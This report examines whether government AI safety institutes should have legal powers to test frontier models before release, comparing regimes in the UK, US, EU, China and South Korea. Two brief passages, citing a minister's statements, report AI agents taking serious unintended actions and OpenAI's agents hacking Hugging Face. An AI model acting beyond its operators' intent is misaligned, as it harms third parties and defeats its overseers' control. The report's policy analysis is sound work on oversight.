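# Government AI safety institutes with legal power to test frontier models before release: design and state capacity

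## What is a government AI safety institute, and what would legal powers add?

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests the most capable AI models and researches the risks they pose. The United Kingdom founded the first in November 2023. It is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI) and is part of the Cabinet Office. The United States announced its own the same month. Since June 2025 it has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the federal standards agency NIST. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan. Most of this testing happens because the companies that build the models agree to it. Making it a legal duty raises the separate questions of what the law should allow an institute to do and whether the institute could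 do it in practice.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models are trained on very large amounts of text and other data, and a single one can write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer. The declaration that governments signed at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, placed the frontier at models which "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so the definition changes as the technology does. Lawmakers need a threshold that a company can check in advance, and they often base it on the amount of computation used in training.

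A model is a trained network, a very large file of numbers (its parameters) that turns an input into an output. A system is the hardware and software that lets people use one or more models, including the interface, the filters and any tools the model can operate. The deployment context is who uses the system, through what product, with which tools, safeguards and monitoring, and for what purpose. The same model can be harmless in one context and dangerous in another, which limits what evaluators can learn from testing the model alone.

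### Why governments wanted their own tests

In 2023, most evaluations of frontier models took place inside the companies that had built them. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave this as a reason for founding a public body, because the companies' tests followed no common standard and no outsider could verify the results. Another reason it gave was that testers need secret government information about weapons to find out whether a model would help somebody build one.

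The gap in knowledge has persisted. In May 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, described the US government's response after Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought a jump in AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own. The White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. The agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. IFP's explanation is that competition leads companies to keep much of what they know secret, and few people in government have the time or skill to find it out. That is plausible, although IFP chose the example to argue for a larger CAISI budget.

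The British institute began as a smaller taskforce on frontier models, which ministers announced in April 2023 with £100 million. The leading companies promised it priority access to their systems. At the time of the Bletchley summit, the government made the taskforce permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute. Japan set up its own institute in February 2024, after the UK and the US. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) treat the three as a single type: small technical bodies inside government that work only on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. The British and American institutes have since narrowed their public mandates towards national security, and both changed their names at the same time.

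### Three jobs

A government AI safety institute assesses risks, telling ministers which dangers are growing and how fast. It also does safety research, looking for ways to make AI safer and better ways to measure it. Finally, it evaluates particular models by setting them tasks or attacking their safeguards, and recording what happens. Araujo and colleagues divide the work differently, into research, standards and cooperation, but they too find that evaluations are central.

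A letter that the AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) sent to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026 shows how much the jobs depend on one another. Burnham read from it to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. AISI told him that companies now use AI to build their next models, that there is evidence this is speeding up development, and that how far the process will go is "highly uncertain". According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

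This is risk assessment, and AISI could hardly do it well without testing and research. Somebody has to measure how well actual models do AI development work to judge how much they speed it up, and study the safety methods to find where they fail. Testing also depends on risk assessment, because testers need a judgement about risk to know what to look for. The UK Government's founding paper, for example, had already listed the use of AI systems to create more powerful ones among the abilities that AISI might track. Research is needed to check and improve the tests themselves. The same paper warned that evaluators may underestimate a model's abilities, and proposed research to close that gap.

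A law on compulsory testing would directly affect only the evaluation of particular models. If the government neglected the other two jobs, it would collect test results that few of its own people could interpret.

### How an institute differs from a regulator

A regulator applies binding rules to firms, checks whether they comply and penalises those that do not. The founders of the first institutes deliberately gave them none of these powers. The UK Government wrote that AISI "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. Its definition of an evaluation also ruled out a pass/fail test.

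Araujo and colleagues see practical advantages in that choice. A body that makes no binding decisions can stay small and quick because it does not need the procedures that keep official decisions fair and open to challenge. It also avoids some of the political fights over a rich and important industry. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, evaluates general-purpose models and also has a regulator's role under the EU's AI Act. A government that gives its institute legal powers loses part of what made the first institutes quick, unless it gives those powers to a separate regulator and leaves the testing to the institute.

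The institutes had some leverage even without legal power. Araujo and colleagues think that being part of government helped the institutes negotiate access, since a company that refused might bring stricter rules on itself. But this leverage depends on goodwill and politics. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had completed their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. It had no legal right to insist on access in the meantime, although it is hard to say how much a British statute could have done against a request from Washington.

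### From advice to recall

Several distinct powers lie between being able only to advise and being able to take a product off the market. The table lists them from least to most intrusive. The institute might hold a power itself, or a minister or regulator might hold it and act on the institute's findings.

| Power | What the public body can do | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Publish findings and recommend changes | Everything, including whether to share the model |
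| Demand information | Order the company to hand over documents, such as its own test results | Whether outsiders may use the model |
| Demand access | Order the company to let official testers work with the model | When to release it |
| Require a test before release | Make release unlawful until the test has taken place | What to do about the results |
| Delay | Hold the release back for a limited time, for more tests or repairs | Whether to release afterwards |
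| Impose conditions | Allow release only with certain safeguards, users or monitoring | Whether to release on those terms |
| Block | Forbid the release | Whether to appeal, or to change the model and try again |
| Recall | Order the company to withdraw a model already in use | How to replace it |

AISI has only the first of these in law. It tests models before release with companies' cooperation, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that companies can withdraw this cooperation at any time, and that AISI cannot compel disclosure, require changes or block a deployment it considers unsafe. Japan's 2025 AI law goes slightly further than advice. It lets the government request information, issue guidance and disclose noncompliance, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), so a company that refuses risks bad publicity. Every power below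 advice in the table needs some sanction behind it, whether publicity, a fine or a court order. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) lists the lack of sanctions as one of the structural limits of the first institutes.

A legislature does not have to grant the powers in this order. It could, for instance, allow recall without requiring any test beforehand. But once a company has published an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, ordering the company to recall it will not retrieve the copies.

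Mandatory pre-deployment evaluation is the power to require a test before release. It includes a right to access the model and to get enough information to make sense of the test. A company must submit its model and wait for the test to finish, but may then release the model however bad the result. Delaying the release further, attaching conditions to it, blocking it or recalling the model would require separate powers. Similarly, under English law, someone selling a house must commission an energy rating before putting it on the market, but may sell it with the worst possible grade. A landlord, however, generally may not let a house whose grade is too low. Somebody can therefore favour compulsory tests for AI models and still oppose giving any official the power to block a release.

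The distinction is less clear when the law sets no deadline for testing. If the law also forbids release until the institute has finished, the institute can delay a model indefinitely, even if the legislature didn't intend this. A fixed testing period prevents indefinite delay, but it may end before the testers have learned much.

A statute would let the institute test a company's model even when the company would rather not take part, and keep testing after management or the political mood changes. Further powers would let the state act on what it learns.

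### State capacity

These powers are of little use to a government that cannot exercise them. Political scientists use the term state capacity for a government's practical ability to carry out its laws and policies, an idea that owes a good deal to the sociologist Michael Mann. His paper *The autonomous power of the state* (1984) distinguishes two senses in which a state can be powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and put its decisions into effect there. Mann's example is the Red Queen, who could shout "off with his head" and be obeyed if the person was at hand, but had difficulty reaching anyone out of her sight.

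A state can have much of one kind of power and little of the other. Ancient empires had enormous despotic power but little reach. Modern democracies have little despotic power but great reach, so they can tax wages at source but cannot seize a citizen's property on a whim. Mann credits this growth in reach to ordinary techniques such as literacy, faster communications, a division of labour among officials, and common weights and measures. He adds that none of these belongs to the state alone and that the state does not necessarily pioneer them. The testing of AI models fits this pattern. Araujo and colleagues date its take-off to late 2022 and early 2023, in companies and a few nonprofits, before any government had an institute.

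In *What Is Governance?*, Fukuyama (2013) took up Mann's infrastructural sense and defined governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services. Fukuyama proposed judging public agencies by their capacity and their autonomy. Capacity consists of an agency's resources and the professionalism of its staff. An agency has more autonomy when politicians give it fewer and more general instructions. Both extremes are bad, because an agency with no autonomy is overwhelmed by detailed rules and one with complete autonomy sets its own goals. The best level of autonomy depends on capacity, since it is safer to give discretion to skilled professionals than to incompetent or corrupt appointees.

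For an AI safety institute, capacity means people who can run difficult tests, the money to pay them and the computers to run the tests on. Autonomy largely means being able to choose what to test and report what it finds. Fukuyama warns about contradictory instructions, giving the example of Amtrak, the US passenger railway, which could be profitable if Congress did not also require it to serve thinly populated routes. CAISI has a similar mixture of tasks. Those IFP lists include evaluating models for dangers to national security and helping American companies succeed, and IFP concedes that the aims of the administration's AI plan could conflict.

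An institute can easily have legal powers that it lacks the means to use. Suppose a legislature granted every power in the table and nothing else. The institute could order a company to provide access, but without its own engineers it could not tell whether it had received the full model or a restricted version. It could require a test before every release, but with five models waiting and staff for only two tests at a time, it would have to let some through untested or delay them for reasons unrelated to safety. If it blocked a release and the company went to court, the judge would want evidence that the institute had no means of producing. IFP estimates that CAISI's current budget is less than a fifth of what its existing tasks would cost, even without new legal duties.

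How much capacity an institute needs also depends on the companies it oversees. Fukuyama argued against judging a state by outcomes alone, partly because two governments with equal regulatory capacity can get different results if one faces a society better organised to resist. Frontier AI companies are few and rich, and they know more about their models than any official does, so an institute that could oversee another industry well might be too weak to oversee them.

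According to Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on measuring governance* (2013), a common complaint in replies to Fukuyama was that he paid too much attention to governments and ignored governance by private actors. The complaint has some force in AI, because companies and private evaluators already do much of the testing. Part of the capacity that a testing law needs may lie outside the state, and a government could hire or license it. The government would still need enough expertise of its own to know when the outside testers were wrong.

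## Which governments can require tests today?

Among China, the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, only China requires a test before a company may offer a new AI service to the public, and that test mostly concerns forbidden content. The European Commission can demand access to a model and order its withdrawal, but it cannot make a company wait for an official test before release. South Korea and some US states require companies to assess their own models and report the results. The two best-known testing institutes, run by the British and US federal governments, still need companies' agreement to test their models.

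### The US federal government

CAISI negotiates an agreement with each company whose models it tests. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that the agreements let CAISI evaluate a model before release and again afterwards. Its staff attack the model to find weaknesses and look for ways round its safety systems. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI had uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later fixed.

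A government can evidently do a good deal of testing by agreement. But if a company refuses access or offers a restricted version of its model, CAISI has no legal power to require full access.

The White House considered going further in the spring of 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the restricted release of the Mythos model in April prompted the Trump administration to explore, for the first time, government review before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a process in which companies would release such models "after they've been proven safe".

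The executive order of 2 June 2026 was much milder. It set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the federal government access to their models before release. Executive orders direct federal agencies, and a president generally needs authority from Congress to impose duties on private companies. The government can also restrict models in other ways. Ten days after the order, it used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

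On 29 September 2026 the administration and the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that does not give CAISI a right to test anything. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. A company that missed either date would break a promise to the president, which may matter a great deal commercially.

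Voluntary review also has drawbacks for companies. Carvao supports narrow, fast testing by experts, but warns that review becomes risky without statutory limits, clear standards, deadlines, rights of appeal and protection from political interference. Carvao wants Congress to define which models and risks the reviews cover, partly so that the rules survive a change of administration. A company that has only an agreement with CAISI lacks these protections unless it negotiated them.

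### The US states

California and New York are one step higher on the scale of powers, because they can demand information. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's S.B. 53 in September 2025. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes it as the first enforceable US framework for the most advanced AI systems. The law's main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

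Such a company must publish a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as outcomes that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's abilities and intended uses, along with the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. The company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. It must also protect employees who raise safety concerns.

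The company still chooses the tests, runs them and decides what to do about the results. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with these duties. Bad publicity is probably the stronger sanction. Brookings points out that much of the law repeats what the large companies already claimed to do. The law may therefore change little at first, although a company that lost interest in safety could no longer drop those practices quietly.

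New York's RAISE Act is similar and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Legislators in New York and California tried to require outside evaluation but dropped the requirement. According to CSIS, the first version of RAISE required developers to use an outside evaluator, and the sponsors removed this provision after fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar requirement to S.B. 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. Under both laws, a developer only has to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator.

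Illinois has kept the requirement for outside evaluation. According to a CSIS comparison that runs to June 2026, the state's recently approved S.B. 315 makes such evaluation compulsory. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, has the same requirement but was not close to approval. The requirement goes beyond a demand for information because someone other than the developer must examine the developer's work. But it does not give a public institute the right to test, so the state learns about the model only through the evaluator.

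The state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override them with a lighter national law. CSIS argues that Congress should instead treat the state laws as trials and build on what has worked. Only milder bills have passed so far. Newsom vetoed California's earlier S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement.

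### South Korea

South Korea's AI safety institute has a basis in statute but no power over companies. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, allows the science minister to operate an AI safety research institute. The institute's listed tasks include analysing risks, developing evaluation methods and cooperating with institutes abroad, but none lets it require a developer to hand over a model.

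The powers belong to the minister. Developers whose models exceed a computation threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks over the life of the system, and send the ministry the results. If the minister suspects a breach, officials can demand documents, inspect the company's records and order it to stop or correct the violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. That sum is trivial for a frontier developer, so compliance depends on whether the company wants to stay on good terms with the ministry.

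The Korean case shows that a law can establish an institute without giving it the power to require tests. A basis in law makes an institute harder for a later minister to close and may help it plan and recruit, but the institute can still have no more right to access a company's model than a university does.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission much stronger powers, which it exercises through its AI Office. A case would normally begin with a request for documents. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a company to hand over the technical documentation the Act obliges it to keep, including its own test results, and any further information needed to judge whether it is complying.

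Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to establish whether the company is complying. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Such an investigation would most likely follow a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the tests.

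If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the company to reduce that risk. The Commission can also order the company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act calls these orders "requests", but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a company that does not comply with them or that refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

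None of these powers requires a company to get approval before releasing a model. A company whose model poses systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce the risks and notify the Commission, but it can release the model without waiting for a reply. The Act also generally excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, so the AI Office usually won't be able to demand access until after release.

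The Act also does not require companies to bring in outside evaluators, as CSIS notes. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies may sign to show that they comply, goes somewhat further. Signatories agree to give the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they release it. The report is useful for later supervision, but if it arrives on the day of release, officials have no time to check its claims beforehand.

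The duties on companies began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. By early December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for four months, a short time for a case to move from document requests to an evaluation and then an order. The Act also lets the AI Office open a "structured dialogue" with a company before demanding access or corrective measures, which encourages a cautious start.

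The EU can compel access to a model and remove it from the market, but it cannot require an official test before release or delay the release while officials carry one out.

### China

China requires a check before companies release AI services to its public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services with "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization" (in the translation Carvao quotes), and in practice the authorities treat ordinary public chatbots as covered. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator.

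Although this is formally a registration, a company cannot open a chatbot to the Chinese public until the CAC accepts the filing, so the regulator can delay or block a launch. The company does most of the testing itself, or hires someone to do it, and sends the results to the CAC's office in its province. Officials review the file and may test the service with their own questions before the national office decides. The regulator can also suspend a service later if the provider breaks the rules and fails to correct the problem.

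In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document setting out what the assessment involves. A national standard has since replaced it. The document listed 31 risks, including content that undermines the political system, discrimination, and violations of privacy or copyright. The provider had to write at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them, put at least 1,000 to the model and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. It also needed at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with a required refusal rate of 95%. The provider needed another 500 questions to check that the model did not refuse too much, because a chatbot that would not discuss China's history or politics at all could otherwise pass easily. The provider also had to check samples of its training data.

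The CAC counted 302 filings under this system by the end of 2024. The system could handle this many because the tests are standard lists of questions with fixed pass marks, and because companies run them. Finding out whether a model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack is a much more open-ended job. The Chinese experience is therefore some evidence about whether a government can run a checkpoint before release, but much weaker evidence about whether it could evaluate frontier models there.

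The checkpoint also has gaps that matter for frontier risks. The duty applies only to services offered to the public in China, so a developer can use a powerful model internally indefinitely without filing anything.

Carvao sees an institutional similarity between the Chinese rules and CAISI's agreements, because both governments want to see powerful models before it is too late for enforcement. Carvao also says their purposes are very different. China's review is part of a wider system of information control and political supervision, and Brookings likewise contrasts China's centralised control with California's reliance on disclosure. A democratic government that wanted a checkpoint before release would have to keep it from becoming a review of what a model may say, and the Chinese rules don't show how to do that.

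### The United Kingdom's cyber bill

AISI cannot compel access to models, so ministers have continued to secure it by persuasion. In a statement to Parliament on 12 October 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, reported that the government had worked with the companies and the US government to retain AISI's access to the most powerful models before release (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). AISI's scientists were by then evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

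The same day, Narayan told the companies in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." No British law obliges a company to follow that advice. Ministers had been exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security, according to Howse's September report, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026).

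Britain has come closest to a legal power to test with a clause that the government added to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services, such as energy, water and health care, to protect their computer systems. A minister told the Lords on 14 July 2026 that the bill extends these regulations to large data centres, companies that manage IT for others, and companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances, according to Westminster Brief. The list does not include AI developers. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the new categories cover anyone who provides the relevant services in the UK, wherever the business is established.

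The government tabled its AI clause on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it modestly, as a way to help the government understand how cyber security incidents involving AI occur and prevent them from recurring. A week earlier, Narayan's statement had similarly described looking for ways to identify and report near misses, investigate AI incidents and reduce the risk that essential services lose control of AI systems.

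One critic, Smith (2026), reads the clause much more widely in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Smith argues that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require developers to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. On this reading, the bill covers an AI developer as a "critical supplier". If an energy company or a data centre used a model, or built something on an open-weight one, the bill could cover both the model and its developer.

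The difference between the two accounts depends largely on who counts as a critical supplier. The bill that ministers introduced in November 2025 allowed a regulator to designate a direct supplier to an essential service if an incident affecting the supplier's systems could disrupt the service badly enough to significantly affect the economy or society. A developer that sells a power company access to a model running on the developer's own servers could plausibly meet that test. It is harder to see how a developer would meet it merely because the power company had downloaded its open-weight model, unless the new clause relaxes the definition.

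Even on the wide reading, the clause falls well short of requiring tests before release. A model would normally become linked to an essential service when someone in that sector starts using it, which is usually after it has gone on sale. The clause would not cover a model used only by consumers. It could still matter, because many essential services are likely to use the same few models, and testing a model there would also produce knowledge about its use elsewhere.

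The clause also needs further steps before anyone could order a test under it. Telecompaper reports that the government will consult industry and make secondary legislation, the detailed regulations that ministers issue under an act. Those regulations will determine much of what the clause means in practice, including how far officials can go in examining a model. This strengthens one of Smith's complaints, that the government introduced such a broad power at the last substantive stage for amendments and left Parliament little time to examine it.

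Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a more direct route through a new clause, which UK Parliament's list of Lords amendments titles "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers". Judging by its title, the clause would give legal powers to AISI itself, whereas the government's clause works through the rules for essential services. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described AISI in October as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew louder. Enforcement powers would change its relationship with the companies it now has to persuade.

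The government still opposes a general duty to test. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that he rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, arguing that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone. The cyber bill had nearly completed its passage but was not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

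The table sets out the position in early December 2026, from the weakest powers to the strongest check before release.

| Government | Legal powers over developers of frontier models | Official test before release? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None for AISI; the cyber bill may allow some testing linked to essential services | No, only by agreement |
| United States (federal) | None that compel testing | No, only by agreement |
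| California; New York from January 2027 | Demand information, with penalties | No, companies report on their own assessments |
| Illinois (S.B. 315) | Require evaluation by an outside party | No, the evaluator is not a state institute |
| South Korea | Demand information, inspect records and order corrections; the ministry holds these powers | No |
| European Union | Demand information and access, require safeguards, restrict, withdraw or recall | No |
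| China | Require an assessment and filing, hold back a public launch, suspend a service | Yes for public services, mainly on content |

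## Should testing be compulsory, even for companies based abroad?

When testing is voluntary, developers decide whether officials may examine their models. A developer with doubts about its model has more reason than a confident one to stall, or to release first and cooperate later, so officials may know least about the models they most need to examine. Submitting a model also takes staff time and may delay release by a few days, and a less careful rival can avoid both by not submitting. A legal duty to submit models would put all frontier developers in the same position.

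Britain had problems with voluntary access well before 2026. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that the House of Commons science committee was concerned about press reports that AISI could not get some developers' models for testing before release, although the companies had agreed at Bletchley Park to provide them.

The models have since become much more capable. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament on 7 September that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete in AISI's tests had doubled every five months since late 2024. Narayan also described incidents over the summer, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself, in which AI agents took serious actions that their operators had not intended. Three days before the statement, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan in the committee's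 letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A research institute and a parliamentary committee have both lent support to a stricter system. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, called for a British regulator with the power to compel access to models, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) was mostly about other harms, such as discrimination, but it is relevant to who should carry a legal duty. The committee objected that developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to spot risks or prevent harm.

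Business Quarter reports that in December the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, proposed making independent evaluation before release an established requirement, and compared it to the safety assessment of aircraft and medicines. The comparison is apt in that aircraft makers cannot choose whether a regulator inspects their aircraft. But aviation regulators have agreed standards to inspect against, and they usually have legal authority over the manufacturer. Britain has one of the strongest testing institutes in the world, but most of the companies whose models it wants to test are American.

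### How AISI lost access and regained it

There was some warning before the loss of access in September 2026. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that the US executive order in June had envisaged a voluntary preview for the US government alone, before any other "trusted partner" saw a model. A classified threshold would determine which models were covered. In July the Commons science committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. The committee cited American restrictions on Anthropic's latest models and later limits on OpenAI's.

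On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior US official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

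Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. It did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, as AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged. Anthropic had made the model available only to a set of US organisations, and said it was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. OpenAI's response is less clear because it declined to comment.

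On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, follows the Telegraph in attributing the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count an interruption of 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It was probably longer, at least for Anthropic, which had already withheld Mythos 5.1 when Politico published its story.

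### Would a British law have made a difference?

If Britain had already banned companies from offering frontier models to British users until AISI had tested them, the ban would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model in Britain. Parliament could have passed a broader law demanding access to any frontier model, wherever it was sold, but British officials would have had great difficulty enforcing it against an American company that was supplying the model only to American customers.

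Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models were different, because their makers were launching them publicly. If the companies wanted British customers, they would have had to turn down the White House, break British law or postpone the British launch until the US review was over. Postponement seems the most likely choice, and AISI would still have had to wait for the models, along with everyone else in Britain.

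The law might have changed the negotiations, however. Stan describes a request, which a company may decline, although Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing. With a British statute in force, Anthropic and OpenAI could have told the White House that complying would cost them sales in Britain, and asked for an exception. That would have given them some leverage, but they would lose it if Washington replaced the request with a legal ban like June's export controls. A company could then obey both the American ban on sharing a model and the British ban on selling it untested by staying out of Britain.

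So a statute would probably not have got AISI the models any sooner in September. It would be more useful when the company is the obstacle, as some companies apparently were in 2024. Losing early access to a public model matters less than losing access to a restricted one, because AISI can test a public model as an ordinary customer once it goes on sale, although that is too late for the developer to fix problems before release. The law would have helped least with Mythos 5.1, the model AISI had no other way to examine.

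### The Commons committee's ten gaps

While AISI was without access, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was preparing to question the companies. In *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), published on 22 September, members proposed to ask whether companies should decide for themselves which models need independent testing, or whether the law should require tests before release. They also planned to ask what stops competition from producing a race to the bottom in safety.

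*AI adoption, safety and governance* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists three panels for the 13 October hearing: former insiders and researchers, among them AISI's former chief scientist Geoffrey Irving; policy executives from the four companies; and officials, including de Zoete. *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026) reports that a former OpenAI researcher told the MPs about an Anthropic employee who had considered a 5% chance that AI was plotting against humanity. This second-hand account of a guess is weak evidence of the actual probability, but it is better evidence that people inside the companies hold worrying beliefs that a government would not learn about from a product announcement.

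*Guardrails for growth*, a report published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. A duty to test would address some of them much better than others.

| What Britain lacks, according to the committee | Would a duty to test before release supply it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Definitions of harms and acceptable risks | No, ministers and Parliament would have to settle these |
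| 2. Statutory powers to get access to models | Yes, for models on offer in Britain |
| 3. Independent verification of safety claims | Yes, for claims that a test can check |
| 4. Controls on internal deployment, training and containment | No, unless the duty also covered models in internal use |
| 5. Safety evidence before release | Partly, since developers would still have to produce evidence of their own |
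| 6. Mandatory incident reporting | No |
| 7. A power to restrict or halt deployment | No, that is a separate power |
| 8. Stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Partly, because officials would see the model first |
| 9. Liability and redress | No, though people might use test results in court |
| 10. Protection for whistleblowers | No |

The committee agrees that no single measure is enough and recommends combining targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

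On access, it complains that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. A legal power to access models would guarantee only the first of these.

The report also states that firms based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. This limits the powers over access that the report calls for, but does not rule them out. Parliament can set conditions for any company that does business in Britain, wherever it is based, but officials can mostly enforce them only against what the company has in Britain. They can fine a local subsidiary or stop sales, but they have no power to enter a data centre in Texas. A power over foreign developers therefore works only as long as those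 developers want to operate in Britain.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic employ people there, so these companies have reasons other than sales to stay. But a Chinese developer that publishes an open-weight model may have no British staff or revenue. The committee is particularly worried about such models because they are cheap to adopt and difficult to control after release. A power to compel access would add little once they are released, because AISI can download them without permission. Before release, Britain would have almost no means of enforcing it.

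### Would companies stay away?

According to Business Quarter, Reynolds objects to a testing law because British legislation can do little to restrain a technology that companies develop mostly in the United States and China. Reynolds also argues that Britain might lose access to models it needs, including for defence against the risks that AI creates. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) had also warned that companies might leave the British market if the country imposed requirements they did not already meet.

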